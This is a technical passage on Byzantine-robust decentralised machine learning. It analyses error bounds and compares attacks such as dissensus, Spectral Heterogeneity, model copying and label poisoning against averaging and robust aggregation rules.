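Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x*‖² ≤ C λ² p Σᵢ Bᵢ²

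The sum runs over the honest agents. Here x* is the best shared model, p is the number of model weights and Bᵢ is the number of agent i's Byzantine neighbours. The constant C depends on the step size and the curvature of the loss. The false messages do not appear in the formula, so the bound holds whatever those messages are. Doubling either λ or the number of Byzantine neighbours makes the bound four times as large.

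The squares come from squaring the distance at which the honest gradient cancels the attack. Each Byzantine neighbour adds at most λ to a coordinate of the gradient, so Bᵢ of them add at most λBᵢ. For a model with a single weight at distance d from its best value, the honest gradient pulls the weight back with a size of at least ud, so the drift stops at or before d = λBᵢ/u. Squaring this distance and summing over p weights gives λ²Bᵢ²p/u². The theorem gives about the same figure when the step size is as favourable as its conditions allow.

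In the 2020 test bed, u is 0.01, because softmax regression is flat in some directions and only the penalty on large weights curves the loss there. An honest agent had about two Byzantine neighbours. With λ = 0.001, as in the zero-sum test, the bound on the error in each weight is about 0.2. With λ = 0.01, as in the same-value test, it is about 2, and an error that large could easily ruin a linear classifier.

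The same-value attack should come close to that limit. The attackers push every weight up with a force of about 0.02, and only the weight penalty, 0.01x, opposes it, so the weights would eventually settle near 2. Raising all the weights equally does not change the classifier's answers. Raising only one digit's weights would change them, but the honest data would counteract this, so the damage would be smaller than the limit allows. Peng and colleagues did not test this.

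An operator cannot simply make λ tiny. The penalised problem is certain to have the same solution as honest training only if λ is at least

λ₀ = √(H/μ) G

where H is the number of honest agents and G the largest coordinate of any honest agent's own gradient at the best shared model. The third quantity, μ, is the algebraic connectivity of the honest network. It equals H when all honest agents are linked to each other and is near zero when the network almost falls into two parts. (Peng and colleagues write the formula with a singular value, which is √μ.) If all agents have similar data, G is close to zero and a small λ is enough. Agents with different data on a poorly connected network need a large λ, and the error bound grows with its square. Below λ₀ the honest agents may settle at different models, which adds another term to the bound. In the experiments, a larger λ brought the agents closer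 together but lowered their accuracy.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks*, prove a bound of the same form for a related method on networks whose links change over time. Their error disappears if the step size shrinks and there are no attackers. Peng and colleagues' bound for changing networks also contains the number of honest neighbours, so it stays above zero even then.

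### Does it matter that the messages are so large?

In the running example, the zero-sum, same-value and sign-flipping messages are all easy to distinguish from models with value 1. A robust rule might therefore stop all three attacks but still fail against an attacker who sends a plausible message.

Under some rules, an attacker gains nothing in one round by sending a moderate value instead of an extreme one. With a trimmed mean, a more extreme value shifts the result at least as far as a moderate one in the same direction. If the honest models range from 0.6 to 1.4, a message of −8 lowers the trimmed mean to 0.95, while a plausible 0.74 lowers it only to 0.97. The sign-penalty method and clipping with a fixed radius have the same property in a single coordinate.

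Other rules discard whole messages. Gaucher and colleagues study geometric trimming, which drops the b models farthest from the agent's own. It removes −8 without also dropping an honest value at the other end, so the attack has no effect. A message of 0.65 would survive, and the agent would drop an honest 0.6 or 1.4 instead. Gaucher and colleagues warn that under trimming rules a badly designed attack leaves training uncorrupted, so a good result against such an attack shows very little about the rule.

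The direction of a message matters under every rule. Zero-sum and sign-flipping messages point towards zero and beyond, and a same-value message points in a direction that doesn't change the predictions of softmax regression. None of these messages is chosen to do the most damage to a particular rule or network. Attacks from 2019 onwards are designed to improve on both their size and their direction.

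### "A little is enough"

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg proposed this attack on servers in 2019. In the version for exchanged models that He and colleagues use, the attackers estimate the mean m and the standard deviation σ of the honest models in each coordinate and send

z = m − kσ

The plain average then becomes

(1 − β) m + β (m − kσ) = m − βkσ

With k = 1 and honest models from 0.6 to 1.4, σ is 0.26 and the average moves from 1 to 0.974.

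The attackers choose k so that they look like part of a majority. With 30 agents, a majority is 16. Three attackers therefore need 13 of the 27 honest values to lie even further out than their own, which is true of normally distributed values only if k is about 0.05. More attackers can afford a larger k:

| Attackers among 30 | k | Shift of the plain average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
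| 3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 14 | 1.15 | 0.54 |

A few attackers barely move the average in any one round, but their shifts accumulate because they always have the same sign. If the agents only average and the spread between their models halves every round, the shifts add up to no more than twice the first one. During training, though, the agents' gradients keep pulling their models apart, especially when their data differ, which gives the attackers a new spread to exploit in every round.

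In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested the attack on a least-squares problem with three Byzantine agents among 30, where each pair of agents had a link with probability 0.15 in each round. Plain averaging got stuck at a high error, while methods with a penalty on differences converged. The failure of plain averaging is surprising because, under the usual formula, three attackers among 30 have almost no room to shift their values. Hu and colleagues may have used a larger k, or small shifts may have built up over a long run.

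### Inner-product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed this attack in 2019 in *Fall of Empires*, and some papers call it by that title. The attackers send a small negative multiple of the honest mean:

z = −εm

This is the version of sign flipping that reverses the mean, with s = ε, so the plain average becomes (1 − β(1 + ε)) m. When β and ε are both 0.1, the average is 0.89m, and a server that averages gradients would take steps 11 per cent shorter. Of those 11 points, 10 come from the honest gradient that the attacker withholds.

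The attack is aimed at robust rules. When honest gradients are short and noisy, a vector close to zero looks typical, and a rule that selects it moves the model slightly in the wrong direction. The attackers lose this disguise when agents exchange models, because −0.1 stands out among models near 1. Gaucher and colleagues therefore start from the victim's own model and send

z = xᵢ − ζm

If the honest models are nearly equal, the attackers send about (1 − ζ)m, and each round of plain averaging multiplies the models by 1 − βζ. With β and ζ both at 0.1 and no training, the models shrink by 1 per cent per round and halve in about 70 rounds. Sign flipping with s = 4 is the same attack with ζ = 5, so it damages a plain average in the same way but faster.

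He and colleagues tried this attack and "a little is enough" on two small networks with two attackers each. One had ten honest agents with partly random links, and the other had nine in a grid that wraps around at the edges. The honest agents had different data. ClippedGossip did best under all the attacks, and the geometric median came second. The geometric median failed on the dumbbell even without an attack, which suggests that a bad network can harm it more than these attacks do on a better one.

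### Dissensus: a zero-sum attack on differences

He and colleagues designed the dissensus attack for decentralised networks. It keeps agents from agreeing, and the attacker sends victim i

z = xᵢ − (ε/β) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the victim's honest neighbours and β is its Byzantine weight. Substituting this into the plain average gives

xᵢ + (1 − ε) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

With ε = 1, the sum is zero and the victim does not move. With ε = 2, the victim moves as far away from its neighbours as it should have moved towards them.

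Suppose the victim's model is 1, its eight honest neighbours all hold 1.1, and every model, including the attacker's, has weight 0.1 in the average. The neighbours' pull is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so for ε = 1 the attacker sends 1 − 0.08/0.1 = 0.2, and the average is 0.1 + 0.88 + 0.02 = 1. A zero-sum attacker would send −8.8, which would make the average 0.1.

At ε = 1, dissensus is exactly a zero-sum attack on the differences from xᵢ. Subtracting xᵢ from every model in the weighted zero-sum formula from the second section, then adding xᵢ back to the result, gives the dissensus message. According to He and colleagues, the original zero-sum attack also reduces a victim to training alone. That is not quite right for a weighted average, where the victim also loses most of its own model. Dissensus isolates the victim but leaves its model whole, so the original attack is much more destructive against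 plain averaging.

Dissensus has the advantage that its messages move closer to the victim's value as the agents converge. If the neighbours held 1.01, the attacker would send 0.92. That message is still eight times as far from the victim's value as the neighbours' values are, and on the opposite side, so a rule that compares distances could detect it. A smaller ε makes the attack harder to detect but blocks less of the communication.

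When the attacker sends 0.2, a trimmed mean returns 1.0875, close to the 1.09 that the victim would reach if the attacker also sent 1.1. Clipping with a radius of 0.5 gives 1.03, which removes more than half of the victim's progress. With a radius of 0.1, the smallest that leaves the honest models unchanged, clipping gives 1.07.

He and colleagues ran dissensus against ClippedGossip on the dumbbell network, with Byzantine agents attached to both groups. Accuracy dropped considerably as the Byzantine weight grew. At large weights, the average of all honest models did worse than the average within either group, so the groups were moving towards different solutions. They also claim that the attack has no effect on a fully connected network, but their proof shows only that the mean of the honest models does not change there. If each victim receives its own message with ε = 1, every agent stays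 where it was and never reaches that mean.

### Cutting the network at its weakest point

He et al. also prove that on some networks no rule can work. Take two large groups, A and B, with a single link between them, and one Byzantine agent linked to both. Every agent in A holds the value 0. In the first case, everyone in B also holds 0, so the correct mean is 0, but the Byzantine agent pretends to A that it is linked to a third group, which holds 1. In the second case, B holds 1 and the invented group holds 0, so the correct mean is 0.5. Both times, the agents in A see one group with 0 and another with 1, so they can't tell the cases apart. Whatever they compute must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

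Gaucher and colleagues turned the idea of a weak point into an attack called Spectral Heterogeneity. Every network has a Fiedler vector, e, which gives each agent a number, usually positive on one side of the network's weakest cut and negative on the other. The sum f = Σⱼ eⱼxⱼ then measures how far apart the two sides' models are. The attacker sends victim i

z = xᵢ + ζ eᵢ f

which pushes each side away from the other. To compute it, the attacker needs the whole honest network and every honest model.

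The effect on plain averaging follows in one line. Suppose every link has a weight of η and every honest agent has b Byzantine neighbours. One round then changes the gap between the sides to

new f = (1 − ημ + ηbζ) f

Here μ is the algebraic connectivity, as in Peng and colleagues' bound. Honest averaging shrinks the gap by a fraction ημ and the attackers enlarge it by ηbζ, so it grows whenever bζ is larger than μ. Dissensus also tries to widen the differences within each side, which honest averaging would soon remove, while Spectral Heterogeneity targets only the difference that lasts longest.

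Gaucher and colleagues tested the attacks on two fully linked groups of 13 honest agents, with many links between the groups, which gives μ = 16. For every attack and each victim, they searched for the message size that would distort the rule's output most, so the comparison is mainly between directions. After 300 rounds of training a small neural network on MNIST, Spectral Heterogeneity had disrupted the rules ClippedGossip, geometric trimming and IOS more than dissensus or "a little is enough" had. Their own clipping rule, CS₊, held up well. It sets the radius to the 2b-th largest difference, so in the running example, where eight of the nine differences are zero, the radius is zero and a false message has no effect. They ran each learning experiment only once, so small differences between rules mean little.

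Gaucher and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee an improvement on every network with connectivity μ when 2b is at least μ. The table applies their conditions to the network above and to a fully connected one.

| Rule | Condition | Byzantine neighbours covered at μ = 16 | Share of attackers covered, all agents linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 2b < μ | 7 | under 1/3 |
| CS₊ | 4b < μ | 3 | under 1/5 |
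| Geometric trimming | 8b < μ | 1 | under 1/9 |
| ClippedGossip, with the radius from the proof | 8b < μ | 1 | under 1/9 |

These figures are what a rule can guarantee from b and μ alone, and a particular network may tolerate more attackers. Having many honest neighbours is not enough to protect an agent. Even an agent with a hundred honest neighbours in its own group is still in danger if few links lead out of the group.

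### Attacks and tolerated shares in recent work

Gaucher and colleagues tested Spectral Heterogeneity, dissensus, "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation, but not the three standard attacks in their original form. In 2026, Hu and colleagues used sign flipping, Gaussian noise, "a little is enough" and what they call a dropout attack. In the dropout attack, a Byzantine agent multiplies its model by zero in at least half of the rounds on average. The victims receive a vector of zeros in those rounds, so this is a same-value attack with c = 0. With one such agent among ten, agents that averaged soon agreed on a model far from the best one.

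In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) assume that the attackers' data follow a different distribution from everyone else's. In one of their two synthetic tests, the attackers' data follow a different linear relation, and in the other, the attackers distort their inputs and add a constant to the outputs.

The share of attackers varies just as much. Hu and colleagues set it at one in ten for all four kinds of attack. For ClippedGossip, He and colleagues consider it safe for attackers to hold about 10 per cent of the weight in a reasonably well-connected network. Gaucher and colleagues calculate that the guarantee for IOS covers a smaller share of attackers as the network grows, falling to about 1 per cent in a fully connected network with 100 honest agents. These guarantees are cautious, and a rule may withstand larger shares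 in practice.

Zhang and colleagues report reliable results with fewer than about 30 per cent attackers, but they use a different kind of defence. Their agents first train with an existing robust rule, then exchange gradients computed on held-out data, cut their links to suspicious neighbours, and continue with weighted averaging. According to their survey of the literature, earlier methods with a convergence proof all leave some permanent error, which removing the attackers avoids. In tests with 150 agents, 20 per cent of them Byzantine, the final loss was within 0.0001 of the best possible when the attackers' data were clearly different. When the data were only slightly different, the agents found fewer attackers and the loss was higher. Up to 40 per cent of the neighbours the agents cut off were honest, but enough honest links remained. The method depends on all honest agents having the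 same kind of data, so it would not suit a network in which each agent has images of only one digit.

### What the simple attacks are still good for

The worst-case theorems do not depend on any of these tests, because the bound of Peng and colleagues and the guarantees in the table above hold for every message an attacker could send.

But a bound that allows an error of 2 in every weight is little help in predicting how many images a model will classify correctly, and the proofs for the sign penalty do not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Accuracy in practice therefore has to be measured in experiments, and the results apply only to the attacks tested. A convincing test needs an attack designed for the rule and the network, as in the search by Gaucher and colleagues.

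The simple attacks are still useful as a minimum test. They take almost no resources to run, and a method that fails against them can be broken without a cleverer attack. They can also expose an assumption behind a method. In Zhang and colleagues' method, agents check for attackers only once, after a tenth of the training in the synthetic tests, and then average without a robust rule. An attacker who behaved honestly until the check and started sending zero-sum messages afterwards would face no further defence. Their theory excludes this case by assuming that attackers differ in their data from the start.

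## Copied models and false labels: when averaging holds up

DPSGD failed in every test described so far, but in most of them the attackers could send vectors of any size. Averaging does much better when false messages have to stay close to honest ones. This happens when Byzantine agents copy an honest agent's model, and when they follow the protocol but train on data with false labels. Under both attacks, averaging can beat rules designed to resist attackers.

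### Copying an honest model

A copying attacker picks an honest agent, c, and sends c's current model as its own. It needs a link to c, but no data and no training. If all of a victim's Byzantine neighbours copy c, then

average = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + β x_c

where the sum runs over the victim and its honest neighbours. Every vector on the right is an honest model, and the weights still sum to 1. The result is therefore a weighted average of honest models that counts c too heavily. In each coordinate it lies between the smallest and the largest honest value, so the attacker cannot move it to an arbitrary target.

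Suppose nine honest models have values of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, with a mean of 1, and an attacker adds a tenth model with equal weight. An attacker that copies an honest model does the most damage by copying an extreme one. If it copies 1.4, the average is 1.04. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end removes the 0.6 and one of the two 1.4s and returns 1.05, which is slightly worse than using no defence.

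Over many rounds, the copies multiply the influence of c's training data. Suppose 30 agents are all linked with equal weights and six of them copy c. Each average gives c's model a weight of 7/30 and every other honest model 1/30. With small step sizes, the agents learn roughly what they would learn if c's images appeared seven times in the training data. The attack is almost harmless if c's images resemble everyone else's, so researchers test it on data divided among the agents by digit.

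### Nine agents for one digit

In 2020, Peng and colleagues ran the attack on their network of 30 agents, with three agents per digit. The six Byzantine agents held all the images of 8s and 9s, and they all copied one randomly chosen honest agent. The honest agents never saw an 8 or a 9, so their accuracy could not exceed about 0.8. DPSGD reached satisfactory accuracy, and the sign-penalty method almost matched it. The two trimmed-mean methods, ByRDiE-S and BRIDGE-S, did badly.

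Peng and colleagues' explanation is that nine agents (the six copiers and the three honest agents with that digit) in effect train on the same digit, so rules that work like a majority vote emphasise this digit and neglect the rest.

Suppose, as a simplification, that all 30 agents are linked and each drops the six largest and six smallest values in every coordinate. Agents with images of 3s raise the weights that favour the answer 3, while agents with other digits lower them. Only three agents have 3s, so trimming can remove all three of their values. Nine agents raise the weights for the copied digit, so at least three of their values remain. On this account, an agent that allows for six attackers would lose digits even if every agent were honest, and the copies mainly determine which digit remains.

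Averaging keeps all the digits but in the wrong proportions. In the fully linked case, the copied digit gets 30 per cent of the weight and each of the other seven gets 10 per cent. Training a classifier on data in which one digit is three times as common as each of the others raises that digit's score by about ln 3, or 1.1, relative to the rest, which changes the answer only for images where its score was already close to the highest.

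Peng and colleagues set the sign-penalty method's penalty parameter to 0.02 for this attack, up from 0.001 for the zero-sum attack. With about four Byzantine neighbours per agent, the proven bound allows an error of about 8 in every weight. The method still came close to the best possible accuracy, so the bound is far too loose for this attack.

### Copied gradients and larger networks

The 2018 server experiments of Li and colleagues include the same attack with gradients. They used 20 workers, two per digit, and every Byzantine worker sent the gradient of worker 1. Four attackers removed two digits from the honest data, which limits accuracy to about 0.8. In this case Krum failed, and RSA did better than the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median. Eight attackers removed four digits, which limits accuracy to about 0.6. RSA came close to that limit, while Krum and both medians failed.

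With four attackers, the server receives five identical gradients. Krum favours gradients with close neighbours, so it probably picked one of these five in nearly every round, and the model would then learn only a single digit.

Each gradient in effect pulls on a geometric median with a force of 1. The following estimates assume that gradients for different digits are equally long and at right angles, and that two workers with the same digit have nearly the same gradient. With four attackers, there are five identical gradients, and the workers with other digits exert a combined pull of about 10.6. This is more than 5, so the median moves away from the copies. With eight attackers, there are nine identical gradients and the opposing pull is at most about 8.7, which is less than 9, so the median stays exactly on the copied gradient. This agrees with the change from partial success to failure,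 although real gradients only roughly fit the assumptions.

In 2023, Peng and colleagues repeated the attack on exchanged models with 100 agents, 20 of them Byzantine, and called it "sample-duplicating". Ten agents shared each digit, so 30 of the 100 again represented the copied digit, and the limit was again 0.8. Three sign-penalty methods, including two new ones that use variance reduction, came close to this limit, while both trimmed-mean methods failed. The new methods did best with a penalty parameter of 0.02 and worse when it was ten times larger or smaller.

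In the 2020 and 2023 tests, accuracy fell for all methods as the share of copiers grew. Some of that loss is unavoidable if adding attackers removes more digits from the honest data.

### Honest training on false labels

In a label-poisoning attack, some agents, called poisoned agents, hold correct images with false labels. They compute gradients, average their neighbours' models and send their own models exactly as the protocol requires. Such an attack could happen when people control the labels but not the software, for example when users who help to train a content filter mark harmful posts as safe. Label flipping is a version that follows a fixed rule, such as labelling every image of digit b as 9 − b, so that 3s are labelled as 6s.

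False labels can change a softmax model only so fast. For an image v, the gradient for the weights of digit m is

(pₘ − yₘ) v

where pₘ is the probability that the model gives to digit m, and yₘ is 1 if the label is m and 0 otherwise. Relabelling a 3 as a 6 changes y for those two digits, so it changes the gradient by v in one block of weights and by −v in another. The size of the change depends on the image and not on the current model.

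In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues use this limit to prove a guarantee for weighted averaging without a defence. The same four researchers first studied systems with a server, in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024). They proved that the error of plain averaging is of the best possible order when the workers' data differ enough, and left decentralised networks for later work.

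### An error that does not depend on the graph

The 2026 theorem uses two distances. Let ∇f be the average gradient of all honest agents, computed on their full data. An honest agent's own gradient lies within ξ of ∇f for every model, so ξ measures how much the honest agents' data differ. A poisoned agent's gradient lies within A of ∇f. If δ is the poisoned share of all agents, then after many rounds averaging leaves an error of order

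δ² A²

The error here is the squared length of ∇f at the mean of the honest models. It would be zero at the best shared model.

The main step of the proof is short. The mixing weights are doubly stochastic, so averaging doesn't change the mean of all the agents' models. Only the gradient steps move it, and they move it along the average of all the gradients, honest and poisoned. If every agent held the same model and g̃ were the average poisoned gradient, that direction would be

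(1 − δ) ∇f + δ g̃ = ∇f + δ (g̃ − ∇f)

It differs from ∇f by at most δA, so training can stall only where the norm of ∇f is at most δA. Squaring this bound gives the error. The expression has the same form as the effect of one message on an average, m + β(z − m), with the poisoned share replacing the Byzantine weight β.

The graph determines how quickly the agents come to agree, and so how many rounds the guarantee requires, but it does not appear in this calculation. For ten agents in a line with the paper's mixing weights, the theorem requires about 21,000 L² rounds, where L limits how fast the gradients change with the model. Further rounds reduce the remaining disagreement but not δ²A².

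The copying attack nearly fits the same theorem. If an agent trained on a duplicate of an honest agent c's images, its gradient would be within ξ of ∇f, so A would equal ξ. A copier sends c's model instead of training on c's data, but the two cases are similar enough to help explain why DPSGD coped with the attack.

### Why robust rules depend on the graph

A robust rule is applied to the models one agent receives, so the poisoned share in each neighbourhood matters more than the share across the whole network. Peng and colleagues define the local contamination rate δ_max as the largest share of poisoned models that any honest agent has to combine, counting the agent's own model in the total. When the honest agents' data differ so much that A and ξ are of the same order, the lowest error that a broad class of robust rules can achieve is of order δ_max² ξ², compared with δ² ξ² for averaging.

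That class contains the trimmed mean, FABA and IOS, which return the honest value whenever all honest inputs agree and form a majority. FABA repeatedly discards the model farthest from the average of the remaining models, and IOS does the same with a weighted average. The clipping rules aren't in the class, because a clipped false message still moves the result slightly.

The proof of the lower limit shows how such rules can ignore honest data. It uses four honest agents, all linked to each other, and four poisoned agents. Each honest agent has two poisoned neighbours, so it combines six models, including its own. In the first case, all honest agents have data with label 1 and all poisoned agents have label 2. In the second, two of the honest agents have label 2 and everyone else has label 1. In both cases, an honest agent sees four models trained on label 1 and two trained on label 2. The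 rule returns the majority model, which is right in the first case but ignores half of the honest data in the second.

In the first case, the correct weight for label 1 is 100 per cent, and averaging over all eight agents gives 50 per cent. In the second, the correct weight is 50 per cent, and averaging gives 75 per cent. The robust rule gives 100 per cent in both cases, so the worst error is 50 percentage points for either method. The example proves a limit for robust rules but does not show that averaging is better. Half of the network is poisoned, but only a third of each honest agent's inputs are poisoned.

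The guarantee for robust rules also needs the honest agents to be well connected without the poisoned ones, and it needs δ_max to be small. Peng and colleagues conclude that averaging can beat robust rules on sufficiently different data when any of the following holds:

1. The poisoned share of the network is smaller than the local contamination rate.
2. The honest agents are disconnected once the poisoned agents are removed.
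3. The honest agents are sparsely linked and the local contamination rate is high.

### Ten agents, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues first illustrate this with ten agents that each hold one MNIST digit, one of which flips its labels. Weighted averaging holds up well on a dense graph called the two-castle graph. It also holds up well on a fan graph, where the honest agents form a line and the poisoned agent is linked to all nine of them. Five robust rules (the trimmed mean, FABA, IOS and two forms of clipping) lose much of their accuracy on the fan graph and fall behind averaging.

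The weights explain part of the difference. They follow the same formula as in Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments, so every honest agent gives the poisoned agent, which has nine links, a weight of only 0.1. A trimmed mean does not use these weights. An honest agent at the end of the line combines three models: its own, one from an honest neighbour and the poisoned one. If it drops the largest and smallest value in each coordinate, it keeps only one of the three values and often discards what its honest neighbour has learned.

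The main experiments add a line graph in which the poisoned agent separates the honest agents into two groups. They also add ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with ten classes per agent. These are the results for data divided by class:

| Graph | Poisoned share of network | Local contamination rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | 1/10 | 1/9 | averaging is among the best |
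| Line | 1/10 | at least 1/3 | averaging is best, and five robust rules lose much accuracy |
| Fan | 1/10 | 1/3 | averaging is best, and the trimmed mean, FABA and IOS lose much accuracy |

On the line network, the five rules with severe losses are the trimmed mean, FABA, IOS, RFA (a geometric median) and LFighter, which groups gradients to find flipped labels. The two clipping rules avoid severe losses, which fits ClippedGossip's good result on the dumbbell network. The poisoned agent relays models faithfully and is the only route between the two honest groups, so an agent that rejects its messages loses every class held on the other side.

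The theory predicts these results better for some graphs than for others. On the fan, δ_max² is about 11 times δ², so a clear win for averaging is expected. On the two-castle graph the ratio is only 1.23, and because the theorems hold only up to constant factors, those factors could easily outweigh such a small difference.

Averaging loses its advantage when the agents' data are similar. With data divided at random, all methods came close to the attack-free accuracy on the two-castle and line graphs, but robust rules such as IOS did better than averaging on the fan graph. With moderately different data, FABA and IOS were best on the two-castle graph. The formulas suggest that this is because ξ and the error of a good robust rule are both close to zero when all honest agents have similar data, while A stays large.

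A larger test used Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, on the two-castle graph. Averaging did worse than the robust rules when the data was split among agents at random or with moderate differences. When the data was split by class, averaging finished in the top two, slightly behind RFA. Peng and colleagues then tested two and three poisoned agents out of ten, and one out of 20 and out of 30. Averaging stayed in the top three throughout, a good result for a method without a defence, but not a clear win.

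Dividing the data by class also makes the attack unusually mild. If the poisoned agent holds the 3s, no honest agent has any, so every method gets roughly a tenth of the test images wrong however well it resists the attack. Labelling those 3s as 6s does little extra harm, because it contradicts no honest agent's data and the real 6s keep their label. False labels can do more damage when honest agents hold the same classes. The moderately different case is closer to this, and averaging was not the best method there.

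### Why the guarantee excludes the three standard attacks

Any message can be rewritten as the result of a training step with a false gradient. If the sender's average before the step is x and it sends z, the gradient that would produce this message is

g̃ = (x − z) / γ

In the running example, all honest models equal 1, and each coordinate of a softmax gradient is again at most 1 in absolute value. The table gives the implied gradient in one coordinate for two step sizes.

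| Attack | Message | Implied gradient, γ = 0.01 | Implied gradient, γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | −8 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Same-value | 100 | −9,900 | −99,000 |
| Sign-flipping | −4 | 500 | 5,000 |
| False labels, γ = 0.01 | 0.99 to 1.01 | −1 to 1 | not applicable |
| False labels, γ = 0.001 | 0.999 to 1.001 | not applicable | −1 to 1 |

A smaller step size normally makes training more precise, but under the three standard attacks it makes A larger. The theorem sets the step size γ to 1/√K for K rounds, so A would grow as training gets longer. For zero-sum and sign-flipping messages, A also grows with the size of the honest models, and no fixed limit on A holds for every model. The same-value attacker can choose any constant.

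With fixed offsets, the formula still works and only the bound becomes useless. In the four-agent regression problem, an offset of 100 drove the models to 31,250. At the step size of 0.0008, that offset is equivalent to a gradient error of 100/0.0008 = 125,000. The attacker's share is a quarter, so δA is also exactly 31,250.

Copied models do not have this problem. The differences between honest models shrink roughly in proportion to the step size γ, so the implied gradient stays limited.

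A wrong sign in the training step is a much less serious fault than a wrong sign in the message. A softmax agent that reverses its gradient but otherwise follows the protocol stays within the guarantee, because reversing a gradient doesn't make it larger. An agent that reverses the whole model it sends falls outside the guarantee, even if it doesn't enlarge the model. In the running example, it sends −1, which implies a gradient of 200 at γ = 0.01.

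### What an operator would have to know

An operator can rely on the theorem only if they know that attackers can change labels but not the software that trains and sends models. They cannot confirm this from the models they receive, because an attacker can behave honestly at first. They could know it if, for instance, the devices let their owners supply labels but not alter the program.

The software also has to report the number of links truthfully. On the fan graph, the poisoned agent gets a weight of 0.1 because it has nine links. If it reported only one link, most honest agents would give it a weight of 0.25, and the two at the ends of the line would give it 1/3.

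Averaging also holds up only if the possible labels are limited. A classifier with ten classes has only nine wrong labels for each image, but a regression label can be any number. In the four-agent problem, an agent that trained honestly on data values of one million would move the shared model to 250,000. Altered images pose a similar danger if the software accepts pixel values of any size, because the gradient grows with the pixel values.

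Choosing between averaging and a robust rule requires estimates of δ, δ_max and how A compares with ξ. Peng and colleagues measured the distances corresponding to A and ξ during training and found them bounded, and of the same order when data were divided by class. They could measure them because they knew which agent they had poisoned. An operator would have to estimate them from a trial with deliberately false labels, and real attackers might choose different labels.

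Even a small overall error can be concentrated in one class. Peng and colleagues mainly consider attackers who want to make the model worse in general. An attacker who labels only one kind of spam as safe wants the model to accept that kind, and δ²A² does not limit how much of the error falls on those messages.
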